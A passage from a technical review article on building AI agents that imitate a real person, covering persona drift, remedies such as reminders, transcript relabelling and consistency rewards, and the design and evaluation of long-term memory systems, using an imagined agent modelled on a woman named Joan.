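| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No profile | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

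The agents' self-descriptions held steady while observers saw the high and moderate traits fade. A questionnaire can miss this because the profile is still in the context window, so when an item asks about a trait in the profile, the model only has to look up the answer. In ordinary conversation, nothing prompts the model to show the trait. Joan's agent could likewise confirm that she is blunt, yet do so in a long, soothing paragraph. The two measures can differ widely, as they did for agents without a profile, which gave themselves about 15 points while observers saw almost no ADHD traits.

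Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the falling ratings. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the traits less chance to appear, the bland partner may have discouraged lively answers, and the observers may judge longer texts differently. The observers also agreed less by the end. But each rating covered the whole conversation up to that point, so if the observers averaged over it, the last few turns may have shown even less of the persona than the final scores suggest. No one tested people with ADHD in the same conversation, so it is unclear how much their visible traits would vary.

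The drop also varied by model. With the high-trait profile, observer ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of the same researchers found a different problem in simulated patients. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used five published case descriptions, each with a known score on a questionnaire that rates eating disorder severity from 0 to 6. The agents were extremely consistent between conversations, giving exactly the same answer in all 50 runs for 30 percent of the combinations of question and test condition. But all six models overestimated severity, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. For the mildest case, which had a true score of 2.64, the models' averages ranged from 4.08 to 5.37.

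Like Agent A in the trust-in-the-council example, the models were steady but wrong. They scored patients differently on behavior, such as how strictly a patient dieted, but gave nearly all of them close to the maximum score for distress about their bodies. Giving the models a full case history instead of just a diagnosis and a few numbers hardly changed the scores.

Over nine exchanges, the eating-disorder agents' self-reported severity rose slightly in four of the five models tested, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. These agents became more stereotypical of the illness, while the ADHD agents had kept their self-descriptions but lost some of the behaviour. The ADHD profiles were invented and the eating-disorder agents were based on clinical case descriptions, so neither study tested an agent built from a real person's own words.

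### Very long sessions

When a session outgrows the context window, software can replace the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. This might reset drift, since it removes much of the text that caused it. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 57 real programming sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. It studied the ordinary assistant persona of coding tools, so drift here again means moving away from that persona.

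Ding and colleagues copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question could not affect the session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. An assistant in its default manner tends to reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may pick Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). They subtracted this score from the score the tested model got after meaningless filler text of equal length, so the gap reflects the session's content and not only its length.

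Compaction made almost no difference: across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, well within the 0.08 margin set in advance as negligible. Drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterwards, so it didn't build up over time. Text from unrelated coding sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, caused similar drift.

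These results fit copying better than a gradual loss of early instructions. In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organisations read a session that Claude had written, and 17 of them shifted by at least 0.3 points. Most of the models were therefore continuing another model's conversation, and Ding and colleagues interpret the shift as the models picking up the transcript's manner. Neither model family nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the shift. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 points and the larger Opus 4.1 hardly at all, the opposite of what Choi and colleagues' result would suggest. Newer models also vary. In September 2026, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

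The overall amount of drift is uncertain. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of only 0.165 points, and five judge models gave conflicting results on whether the average gap was positive. Their results were more consistent on which models drifted more. A builder of Joan's agent shouldn't count on a summary to restore her voice.

### Reminding the agent

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. The developer's software inserts Joan's profile, or a short version of it, before each new message, so it is always close to the reply. This takes up room in the context window and gives the model more to process at every turn. Li and colleagues compared repetition with their own method, split-softmax, which increases the model's attention to the system prompt while it writes. They found that split-softmax gave a better trade-off between following the prompt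 and performing well on other tasks. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

Ding and colleagues tried a single reminder of about 78 tokens, which told the model that it was an AI with no preferences and gave an example of the output format they wanted. This raised nearly all the models' scores close to the maximum. But a model that has just read that it has no preferences will deny having a favourite language, so it can score well by looking up the answer, as with the ADHD questionnaire. On other formatting tasks, the reminder worked no better than a comparable exchange that did not mention the persona, so part of the benefit may come from any interruption.

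Reminding an agent of its role does not always keep it consistent. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that were told at every step to stay in their roles, and whose replies were regenerated when they forgot them. The agents still often departed from their profiles. Some simulated patients with depression, for example, became cheerful after a few turns of counselling.

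### Rewriting the history from the agent's viewpoint

When two agents talk, one can lose track of which speaker it is. For instance, a simulated client might start advising its adviser. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) suggests that the transcript's speaker labels contribute to this. Chat models learn from conversations in which a "user" asks and an "assistant" helps. If an agent receives a shared transcript that labels its own lines as the user's, the labels conflict with its role.

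Their remedy changes only how the software presents the history:

1. The software stores each line with its actual speaker, such as client or adviser.
2. Before the client replies, the software makes a copy in which the client's lines carry the label SELF and the adviser's carry PARTNER.
3. The client's model writes its reply from that copy.
4. Before the adviser replies, the software makes another copy with the labels reversed.

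Luo and Laban tested nine pairings of three models in conversations of up to 20 messages. Human annotators found that an agent had taken on its partner's role in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with ordinary transcripts, depending on the pairing, and in none of those with relabelled transcripts.

Relabelling had a smaller effect on persona drift. Luo and Laban asked the client about its values, ways of coping and motivation before and during the conversation, and compared embeddings of the answers. Relabelling reduced the distance between early and later answers by 0.006 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2, and in one model the change for motivation was not reliable. These questions again measure self-description, so they could miss a change in manner.

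Relabelling would probably do little for an agent that talks only with Joan's niece, because the agent's lines are already labelled separately from the niece's. It could help more in a group chat, or when a builder pastes in Joan's old messages and the software needs to show which lines are Joan's.

### Rewarding agreement

Training can address drift more directly. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas* used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, receives scores for them, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. An agent with a written profile P talked with another model. After each reply r_t, a judge model gave 1 if the reply agreed with the profile and 0 if it did not. The score for a conversation with T replies is the average:

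C_profile = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t)

For Llama-3.1-8B, training raised this score by 58.5 percent in open conversation, 20.6 percent for simulated students and 37.6 percent for simulated patients. The training worked better than fine-tuning on example conversations, and scores stayed high as conversations got longer. The judge agreed with human raters on 75 to 90 percent of its decisions about the profile, depending on the task. The gains may not carry over to other tests, because Consistent LLM, which was also trained for consistency, did poorly in Kim and colleagues' interrogations.

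Rewarding agreement can also lock in a mistake. Whether it does depends on what the judge compares each reply with. The researchers defined a second score, which compares every reply with all the agent's earlier ones and takes the worst result:

C_self = (1/(T−1)) Σ min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t), for t from 2 to T

Suppose Joan honeymooned in the Lake District, but her agent answers "Lisbon" in its third reply. The conversation runs to 20 replies, and the niece returns to the subject at replies 10, 15 and 20. If the agent repeats "Lisbon" each time and makes no other slip, it scores 19/19 = 1. If it gives the right answer from reply 10 onwards, replies 10, 15 and 20 each contradict reply 3, and it scores 16/19 ≈ 0.84. Unless the judge makes an exception for corrections the agent acknowledges, training on this score teaches the agent to repeat its error.

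The researchers trained on agreement with the profile, which avoids this problem if the profile correctly lists the Lake District as the honeymoon destination. If the profile doesn't mention the honeymoon, both answers get full marks, and if it wrongly lists Lisbon, training rewards the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of view. They also suggest training on all their consistency scores together in future, which would bring back the incentive to repeat "Lisbon".

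The simulated eating-disorder patients show why more consistency would not always help. They already gave nearly identical answers from one conversation to the next, so a reward for self-agreement would have corrected almost nothing. The judge would have needed the real patients' scores to reduce the simulated patients' exaggerated severity.

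## How do memory systems carry a person's history between sessions?

An agent needs a memory store to recall in Thursday's session what it said on Monday, because neither a reminder nor further training can provide that information. The builder has to decide what to store and how the software retrieves it.

### Three things to remember

An agent imitating Joan has to remember:

- Joan's life, as the source record describes it
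- what the agent itself has told people, including details it invented
- what each conversation partner has told the agent

Developers designed most memory systems for assistants, which have no life story to remember. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, divides factual memory into facts about the user and facts about the environment, such as the state of a document. Facts about Joan, whom the agent imitates, fit neither category. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a similar gap in memory tests, which check what the user said or prefers but not what the user and the agent have established together over several sessions. Such tests would miss the honeymoon that Joan's agent invented for her niece.

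If a memory system keeps everything in one store as plain sentences, an entry that reads "honeymoon in Lisbon" could be a fact from Joan's letters, a guess the agent made, or the niece's own travel plan. If it was a guess, in the next session the agent will treat it as part of Joan's life. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related confusion, in which a model mistakes its own errors for facts the user supplied. The six models tested recognised their own content almost perfectly when the task demanded little memory, but lost that advantage after a delay.

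A shared store also mixes up people. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) examined the text that memory systems give a model before it replies. They loaded ten long conversations from a public test set into one store and asked about speakers who shared a first name with someone in another conversation. In 54 percent of cases, the retrieved text included a fact from a namesake's conversation. Filtering by participant reduced this to 30 percent. On artificial data, a strict filter that kept only facts about the conversation partner eliminated the error, but it found just 2 percent of the facts needed to answer questions about third parties. The strict filter would therefore work poorly for Joan's agent, since families mostly ask about each other.

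Privacy is another reason to separate them. If the niece tells the agent that she is pregnant, her mother shouldn't learn it from the agent the next day. *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), a company paper about invented characters with continuing lives, recommends one memory for the character and a separate one for each user, because merging them can leak a user's private information into the character that everyone talks to.

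But the agent's statements about Joan have to be available in everyone's sessions, or it may tell two nieces different stories about her honeymoon. It therefore makes sense to give an imitation agent a protected record of Joan's life, a shared log of what it has said about her, with inventions marked, and a file on each conversation partner that the software opens only in that partner's sessions. *ID-RAG* (2025) implements part of this separation by keeping an agent's beliefs, values and goals in a network of linked facts, apart from its memory of events. At each step, the software retrieves relevant events, uses them to search the identity network, and gives the model both results.

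### The memory cycle

Jain, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *AUGUSTUS*, describe an agent's work as a loop of encoding information, storing it, retrieving it and acting on it. A store that lasts for years also needs updating and deletion. Suppose the niece mentions that she has left the bank and become a teacher:

1. Writing: a model condenses her message into an entry, ideally with the date and the speaker.
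2. Storing: the software saves the entry along with whatever it needs to find it again, such as keywords or an embedding.
3. Retrieving: when the niece later complains about her week, the software finds the entry and copies it into the context window.
4. Updating: the software looks for an older entry that says she works at a bank, and retires it.
5. Deleting: if she asks the agent to forget her job, the software erases the entry and anything derived from it.

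A memory system needs a way to replace outdated facts. On Deng and Sinchaisri's artificial data, 70 percent of prompts contained an outdated value when the store had no way to resolve updates. When the software matched each new value to the one it replaced, none of the 1,200 prompts did. But that data used a short, fixed list of properties, such as the time of a meeting. On ordinary chat histories without such a list, the best method recognised only about 6 percent of updates, in a small sample of 32. If the system misses an update, both the old and new values stay in the prompt, and the model may still pick the right one. But if it files a new fact under the wrong heading, it can drop a fact that is still true, leaving no sign in the prompt that anything is missing.

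Retiring an entry does not erase it. Deng and Sinchaisri warn that their system keeps old values as history and so would not satisfy a deletion request. A summary written while the niece's job was in the memory store may also still mention it.

### The whole record or parts of it

When the source record is small, such as a two-hour interview, the simplest memory system sends all of it to the model every time. This requires no search, so no passage can go missing because a search failed.

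*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared this approach with a memory system that condenses conversations into short facts. Models with the full history recalled more on most tests, because condensing loses detail. The memory system was competitive on a test about stable traits such as preferences and habits, and it became cheaper after about ten interactions. If Joan's niece sends 40 messages, a model given the full interview processes its 30,000 tokens 40 times, or 1.2 million tokens in all. Retrieving ten 100-token passages per message instead would reduce that to 40,000.

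Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, argue that larger windows only postpone the problem, since a long relationship eventually outgrows any window and the one remark that matters may be surrounded by hours of unrelated talk. They mostly had windows of 128,000 to 200,000 tokens in mind, so their argument is weaker today for a single interview, but it still holds for the two million words that one software executive gave his agent. A builder can also combine the approaches by always including Joan's interview and searching only her letters and the agent's past conversations.

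### Similarity search

Most of these systems search by meaning. An encoder, a small model that turns text into an embedding, processes every stored passage in advance. When a question arrives, the same encoder turns it into an embedding q, and the software compares q with each stored embedding m by cosine similarity:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software copies the k passages with the highest similarity into the model's context window. For the question "Where did you go after the wedding?", it can find a letter about a week in the Lake District even if the letter and the question share no keywords.

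A similarity score measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so a passage can score high even if it is false, outdated or about the wrong person. In Deng and Sinchaisri's tests, embedding search found the current value almost every time, but it also returned outdated versions because they were close in meaning. Even after they removed the outdated values, a keyword search given the participants' names did slightly better, returning the right value with no wrong ones for 87 percent of queries, compared with 84 percent for embeddings. Keyword search is therefore worth keeping alongside embeddings for a family archive full of names and places.

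### Recency, importance and relevance

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, added two more criteria. They built a simulated town of 25 characters, each with a memory stream, a dated list of everything the character had seen and done. For every entry, the software calculates

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each memory entry by adding its recency, importance and relevance, after rescaling each of the three so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the software last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives when the entry is created. Relevance is the entry's cosine similarity to the current situation.

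This works less well for an imitation agent. Suppose the niece asks, "Where did you go on your honeymoon?" The store holds three entries and the window has room for two:

- A: a letter in which Joan describes her honeymoon in the Lake District, last retrieved 60 days ago
- B: a note from yesterday that the niece is engaged and wants a honeymoon in Lisbon
- C: a note from two hours ago that the niece and her mother quarrelled over the wedding guests

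With invented but plausible ratings, the scores come out as follows. Each cell gives the raw value and then the rescaled one.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Lake District letter | 0.001 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: Lisbon plans | 0.887 → 0.90 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 2.50 |
| C: wedding quarrel | 0.990 → 1.00 | 7 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.00 | 1.50 |

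The software retrieves B and C but not the letter, which is the only entry that answers the question. The model's context window now mentions Lisbon but not the Lake District. Without the recency term, the totals would be 1.00, 1.60 and 0.50, and the letter would rank second.

The formula itself causes this problem. With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, recency halves in less than six days, so anything Joan wrote years ago scores almost zero on recency unless the software has retrieved it lately. The agent's own conversations are always more recent than the events of her life. Retrieval also resets an entry's recency, so entries B and C gain from this search while the letter falls further behind. Recency suits characters who live in a simulated present and notes on the niece's week. A builder could stop using it to score the source record and reserve some of the context window for that record.

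Park and colleagues also had the model write reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from many entries. When the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, the model read the latest 100 entries, proposed three questions about them, retrieved entries for each question and wrote down what it inferred, citing its evidence. Without reflections, a character called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often, but with them he chose a woman who shared his interest in research. An imitation agent could use reflections to capture Joan's habits of judgment. The citations are worth keeping because reflections are the model's conclusions about her, and once stored they compete with her own words for space in the window.

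### A fixed core and an archive

A builder may want to keep Joan's most basic facts in the context window so that they don't depend on a search. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) divides the window into three parts: fixed instructions, a queue of recent messages, and a block of limited size for key facts about the user and the character the agent plays. Later systems call this block core memory. MemGPT stores a complete log of messages and an archive for other text outside the window.

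The model moves information in and out of its context window by writing commands, which the software carries out. When the window is about 70 percent full, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save anything important to the core or the archive. When the window is full, the software condenses a batch of older messages, often half a window's worth. The originals stay in the log, which the model can search.

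In a test on short chats between people playing assigned characters, GPT-4 answered 92.5 percent of questions about earlier sessions correctly with MemGPT and 32.1 percent without it. However, GPT-4 without MemGPT had only a summary of the earlier sessions. All five sessions, at about a dozen messages each, would fit in any current model's context window.

For Joan's agent, the core could hold her family, her main dates and a few samples of her writing. In the original design, the model can rewrite the core, and one block holds information about both the character and the user. If the agent talks with many people, it would be safer to lock Joan's part and load only the current person's part in each session. The archive is prone to what *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory blindness". The model may never search for a fact if nothing in the context window hints that it exists.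 Suppose Joan was engaged to someone else before she met her husband, and only an archived letter mentions it. If someone asks whether her husband was her first love, the agent may say yes without searching the archive.

### Linked notes

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, tried to make related memories easier to find together by borrowing from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping notes on cards that refer to one another. Each note contains the original text, keywords, tags and a short description, along with an embedding of all four, a timestamp and links to other notes.

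When a new note arrives, the software finds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and the model decides which ones to link to it. The model can then rewrite the neighbours' keywords, tags and descriptions in light of the new note. To answer a question, the software retrieves the closest notes, usually ten. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls to add a memory and none to retrieve notes, which it finds using links as well as embeddings.

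Links could connect Joan's letter about her honeymoon in the Lake District to a later one in which she vows never to holiday in the rain again. But letting the model rewrite its descriptions of old memories is risky when those memories are a source record. After several chats about Lisbon, the model might redescribe the first letter as an account of one of several early trips. Joan's words would still be stored, but the system might no longer retrieve them when asked about her honeymoon.

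### Extracting and updating facts

Mem0 stores short facts instead of whole messages. After each exchange, it runs these steps:

1. A model reads the new pair of messages, together with a running summary and the previous ten messages, and extracts facts worth keeping.
2. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories.
3. The model compares them and picks one of four operations. ADD creates a memory, UPDATE adds detail to an existing one, DELETE removes one that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

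This suits the notes on the niece, because DELETE can remove the one about her bank job when she says she has become a teacher. Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 also uses over 90 percent fewer tokens than sending the full history.

Using the same steps on the record of Joan's life would be dangerous. If her niece says, "Mum says you went to Lisbon," a model that treats this as newer information could replace Joan's own account of the Lake District with hearsay. The extraction step also reads the agent's replies, so a detail the agent invents can be stored as a fact. An imitation agent therefore needs to let conversations update its notes on a partner, but let only the source person, or someone they trust, change the record of their life. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a network is a little safer, because it marks contradicted relationships as invalid instead of deleting them.

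### Letting the model edit its own memory

As models have improved, builders have begun to let them manage their own memory. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent keeps two text files, one for events and one for general lessons. At the start of each session, the agent sees all the lessons and one line about each event, and it can open the events file to read the rest.

Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested a similar design with Claude Opus 5.5 as an assistant over ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. The memory was a list of items, each with a one-line summary and details, and the model read all of it every morning. At night the model read the day's transcript, added, updated or merged items, and rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance. If the memory exceeded its size limit, which rose from 19,500 to 117,000 tokens, a program removed details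 from the least important items first. After ten nights the agent answered 76 percent of questions about the conversations correctly. An agent whose memory held only the most recent messages that fit answered 14 percent correctly.

The experiment also shows which errors such a memory lets through. Zou altered some of the transcripts before the nightly rewrite. When 40 percent of the messages contained passages or stray words from *Moby-Dick*, recall did not fall, because the model identified the inserted text and left it out. When the same share contained plausible wrong details, recall fell to 60 percent. Even when the correct detail was still in another message, as it often was, the agent got only 40 percent of those questions right, compared with 75 percent when nothing had been altered. An invented honeymoon is this sort of error, because it sounds like Joan and nothing about it would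 stand out during the nightly rewrite.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) proposes a partial safeguard. The model can reorganise the memory freely, but every item keeps a link to the messages that support it, and the surrounding software checks those links before accepting an edit. When answering a question, the agent can read both the item and its source. This would make it easy to spot a claim about Joan that traces back to the agent's own reply rather than to one of her letters.

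### What the person could know

An agent can also misrepresent a person by drawing on information the person never had. If Joan's children add their own letters to the store, it may contain things she was never told. *Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for characters in novels. Its system, ReverieMem, keeps three layers for each character: first-person summaries of the scenes they were in, individual facts, and patterns of behaviour with sample passages, such as how Inspector Lestrade speaks when he defers to Sherlock Holmes.

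Every fact f carries a set V(f) of the characters who could know it. A character can get into this set by taking part in an event, by witnessing it, by belonging to a group in which it is public, or because everybody in the story knows it. For a character c, the software searches only

F_c = { f : c ∈ V(f) }

and only as far as the current point in the story. It begins with the character's own scenes, uses them to work out what is missing, searches F_c for those details, and repeats until it has enough or reaches a limit. If nothing supports an answer, the instructions tell the model to admit in the character's voice that it doesn't know.

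Tang and colleagues tested this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them, and the right choice for the other 1,944 was to decline. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean, so a system can't do well by always answering or always declining.

| System | Answered correctly, % | Declined correctly, % | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
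| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, the best rival | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without the visibility limit | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem with randomised visibility labels | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

Ordinary retrieval found facts well but almost never declined to answer. ReverieMem's lead over its rivals is partly a product of the test, because the same kind of visibility label that controls its search also determines which questions a character should decline. Comparing ReverieMem with its own variants is more informative, and limiting search by visibility adds about 20 points in that comparison. Even so, the full system answered nearly a fifth of the questions it should have declined. The models may have learned some of these answers in training, which a filter on the memory store can't block.

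Labelling is much harder for a real person than for a character in a novel, where the text shows who was in the room and the researchers checked the labels against it. Joan's family may not remember who told her what. A builder can at least record where each item came from and when, and treat anything from another person's papers as unknown to Joan unless there is evidence that she knew it. The builder could also label each item with who may hear it, which would keep the niece's secrets out of her mother's sessions.

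### The "Digital Me"

*Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that combines many of these ideas and is meant to imitate one real person. The agent runs on GPT-4o and keeps three collections: a profile of the person, a memory stream that grows with each conversation, and a table of the people they know. The memory stream also stores summaries of heart rate, sleep and stress from a wristband, and reflections the model writes after each dialogue.

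Retrieval follows Generative Agents but has two kinds of recency, one for the time t_c since the memory was created and one for the time t_a since its last use:

R = 0.4 × 0.9^t_c + 0.6 × 0.6^t_a

Coll and colleagues chose these numbers by trial and error. Under this formula, a new memory starts at 1, while a childhood memory can't rise above 0.6 even right after the agent has used it. But the system selects the top 10 items from the profile and the top 25 from the stream separately, so yesterday's chat can't displace the person's entire past.

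The model then writes its reply in two passes. In the first, it decides the content, using the retrieved memories and the contacts table's information about the partner. In the second, it adjusts the style, using up to 50 earlier dialogues between the imitated person and that partner. If no such dialogues exist, it uses the person's latest 50 messages to others. This could let Joan's agent be blunt with her sister and gentler with her niece.

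The evaluation can't show whether any of this produces a faithful imitation. Martin, the 29-year-old technology enthusiast the agent imitates, is fictional, as is the five-day chat with his friend Peter that supplied the memories, so there are no real answers to check the agent's against. Coll and colleagues asked the agent about five topics and compared its replies with those of plain GPT-4o. The agent mentioned Martin's stalled AI project and an upcoming concert, while plain GPT-4o made up recent events. But plain GPT-4o had received only a general description of Martin, without the chat, so it couldn't have known about either. A fairer comparison would have put the whole chat in its context window, where it would easily have fitted. Each system also had only one short conversation, so the evaluation didn't measure consistency between sessions. Coll and colleagues call it a demonstration,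 not a formal experiment. They compared only the importance ratings with those of real people, and GPT-4o's scores for 22 example memories fell within the normal spread of 73 human raters.

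## What do memory systems lose or get wrong?

Testing a memory system requires a long record and questions whose answers the tester already knows. Two widely used tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, provide both, but they check whether a chatbot can recall facts from its conversations, over several months in one case and about two and a half years in the other. Joan's agent would have to work from letters and diaries, and her niece may ask why Joan changed her mind as well as where she lived. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test closer to that task.

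### Ten invented lives

They generated the lives of ten invented people, working from the general to the particular:

1. A model, Claude Haiku 4.5, expands a set of personality scores into a biography with a family, a job and recurring worries.
2. It plans how the person's opinions, emotions and circumstances will change, and places major events along the way, such as a breakup or a new career.
3. It divides each event into phases. After each phase it updates a short note on the person's energy, stress, mood and preoccupations, which shapes the next phase.
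4. It fills the phases with daily events and notes what happened, what the person felt and what they thought. From these notes it writes diary entries, posts, emails and private messages.

The tested agent receives only the documents, and the notes are the answer key. Each record covers one to three years. Three are about 100,000 tokens long, and the other seven are more than 500,000.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote eight kinds of questions, phrased as if a close friend were asking them on a particular date. The simplest require the agent to recall a single fact, compare two dates, trace a change over a long period or identify a habit. Others require it to explain what caused a change, work out what would have happened after a different choice, or infer something from scattered hints. The eighth kind has no answer in the record, and the agent should say so.

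Hu and colleagues gave two totals for the questions in their January preprint, 1,183 in a table and "approximately 5,000" in the text, and repeated both in the version published at the ACL conference in July. The smaller total is probably right, because the July version also lists 704 questions about opinions, 281 about experiences and 198 about emotions, which add up to 1,183.

### Plain search against organised memory

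The main experiment compared plain similarity search with A-Mem, which links and rewrites its notes, and Mem0, which keeps and updates a list of short facts. For reference, an "oracle" condition gave the model exactly the evidence each question needed. GPT-4o judged the written answers, giving 0 points to an answer that contradicted the record or invented something, 1 to a true but generic answer, and 3 to one that used all the relevant evidence. Hu and colleagues rescale this score to run from 0 to 1 and call it consistency, but it measures whether the agent's answers agree with the record, not whether they agree with each other.

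With GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved items, the results were:

| Measure | Oracle | Plain search | A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the needed documents found | – | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| Questions with a document found for every piece of evidence | – | 22% | 21% | 13% |
| Usefulness of the retrieved text, 0 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Written answers, 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
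| Multiple-choice answers | 89.3% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 87.6% |

Plain search matched or beat the other two on nearly all the retrieval measures, and the same was true with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between 0.72 and 0.84 is roughly the loss due to imperfect memory. The gap between 0.84 and 1 remained even when the model was given the right evidence.

The multiple-choice scores show almost none of this. Mem0 retrieved less than a fifth of the needed documents but still scored within two points of the oracle, presumably because a model can often pick the likeliest of five options without the evidence. The agent won't have options to choose from when Joan's niece asks it a question.

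Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to summarising. When a system condenses a document, it drops dates, exact phrasing, repetition and links between events, and later questions may depend on any of these. Suppose Joan drafts the same apology to her sister six times in one month and never sends it. The summary "Joan wants to make up with her sister" would be accurate but would omit her hesitation.

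The comparison between systems is only indirect evidence for this, because the plain search also stored summaries and extracted facts alongside the original text. A more direct test gave Llama either summaries or original text. Summaries were slightly easier to search, retrieving 19 percent of the needed documents against 16 percent for original text. But with 20 retrieved items, the model chose the right option 86 percent of the time from original text and 70 percent from summaries. With ten items the gap was only four points, and on written answers the two were about equal. The loss is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the set-up. For Joan's agent, a builder could search the summaries and then copy the original letters into the context window.

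Questions without an answer caused a different problem. Search found plenty of related text for them, but they got the worst written answers. One of the invented people, a 42-year-old marketing director called Lao Shen, spends weeks looking at job advertisements. His diary describes opening the recruitment sites and closing them again, wanting to leave his job but terrified of doing so. When a friend asks whether any company has caught his eye, the right answer is that he hasn't got that far. The agent had this diary entry in its context window, but it mistook all his searching for progress and picked an option in which he had already asked old classmates about consulting firms.

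### A stronger model and a longer window

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B were already old when the test appeared, so Hu and colleagues added a trial with Qwen3.5-Plus, a 2026 model with a window of a million tokens. On the shorter lives, with ten retrieved items, A-Mem's condensed memory still did worse than plain search, scoring 0.69 on written answers against 0.77. A-Mem's answers contradicted the record or invented something 11.5 percent of the time, against 6.4 percent for plain search. The trial was small, though. Its multiple-choice scores, 87.2 and 78.2 percent, match 68 and 61 correct answers out of 78, which suggests that it used 78 questions and that the two systems differed by seven answers.

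Hu and colleagues also gave Qwen the entire record with no memory system. It scored 0.80 on the shorter lives and 0.68 on the longer ones, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 percent. They conclude that a dedicated memory system is still essential. That may be true for very long records, but they ran the retrieval systems with Qwen only on the shorter lives, where the full record did best. For a source record the size of a long interview, these results are no reason to use a memory system instead of the full text.

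All ten lives are synthetic, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that real records are noisier and more idiosyncratic. A model that plans the arcs of a life and then writes diaries to fit them may produce characters who explain themselves unusually well.

### Twenty-one days of real messages

For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25 and asked each to chat with two partners through a messaging app for 21 days, sending at least 50 messages a day. The ten resulting conversations average about 17,000 tokens.

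They compared these chats with LoCoMo's, which language models had generated. The generated speakers showed a narrower range of emotions, expressed a lot of empathy, and differed much less from one another than the real speakers did. The real speakers grew closer gradually, while the generated ones often began on intimate terms. The real speakers also made typos, sent 2.3 messages in a row on average (and once 68), and sometimes took more than a day to reply.

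Some participants behaved much the same with both partners, while others changed noticeably, most of all in how quickly they became close. An agent with one fixed manner would be more consistent than the people who changed.

In the first of two tasks that Lee and colleagues then set, a model read the conversation so far and wrote a participant's next message. Giving it more of the earlier conversation did not make its messages more like the participant's in tone, but fine-tuning it on the participant's other conversation helped. The fine-tuned model's messages matched the real ones in whether they reflected on the speaker's own feelings 77 percent of the time, up from 62 percent, though the overlap in wording stayed at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap is hard to interpret because the participant could have sent many other messages at that moment, and nobody measured how well a close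 friend would have guessed.

The second task was a memory test of 728 questions. The model received either the full conversation or a list of events in the speakers' lives that human annotators had drawn up. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

| Questions that need | Full conversation | List of events |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from several sessions | 52% | 27% |
| The order or timing of events | 74% | 50% |
| Common sense applied to the conversation | 62% | 35% |

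This is better evidence than CloneMem's that summarising loses information, because the conversations were real and people wrote the summaries. However, a list of events is a drastic summary that leaves out most opinions and jokes. Today's models would surely do better with the full conversation, but no model can recover what the annotators left out of the list.

Three weeks is also short for an agent that a family might use for years. *Identity from the Outside*, a framework published in 2026, reports finding no study in which judges talked to such an agent over weeks or months to see when they noticed that it wasn't the person and what made them notice.

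### Where a memory gets lost

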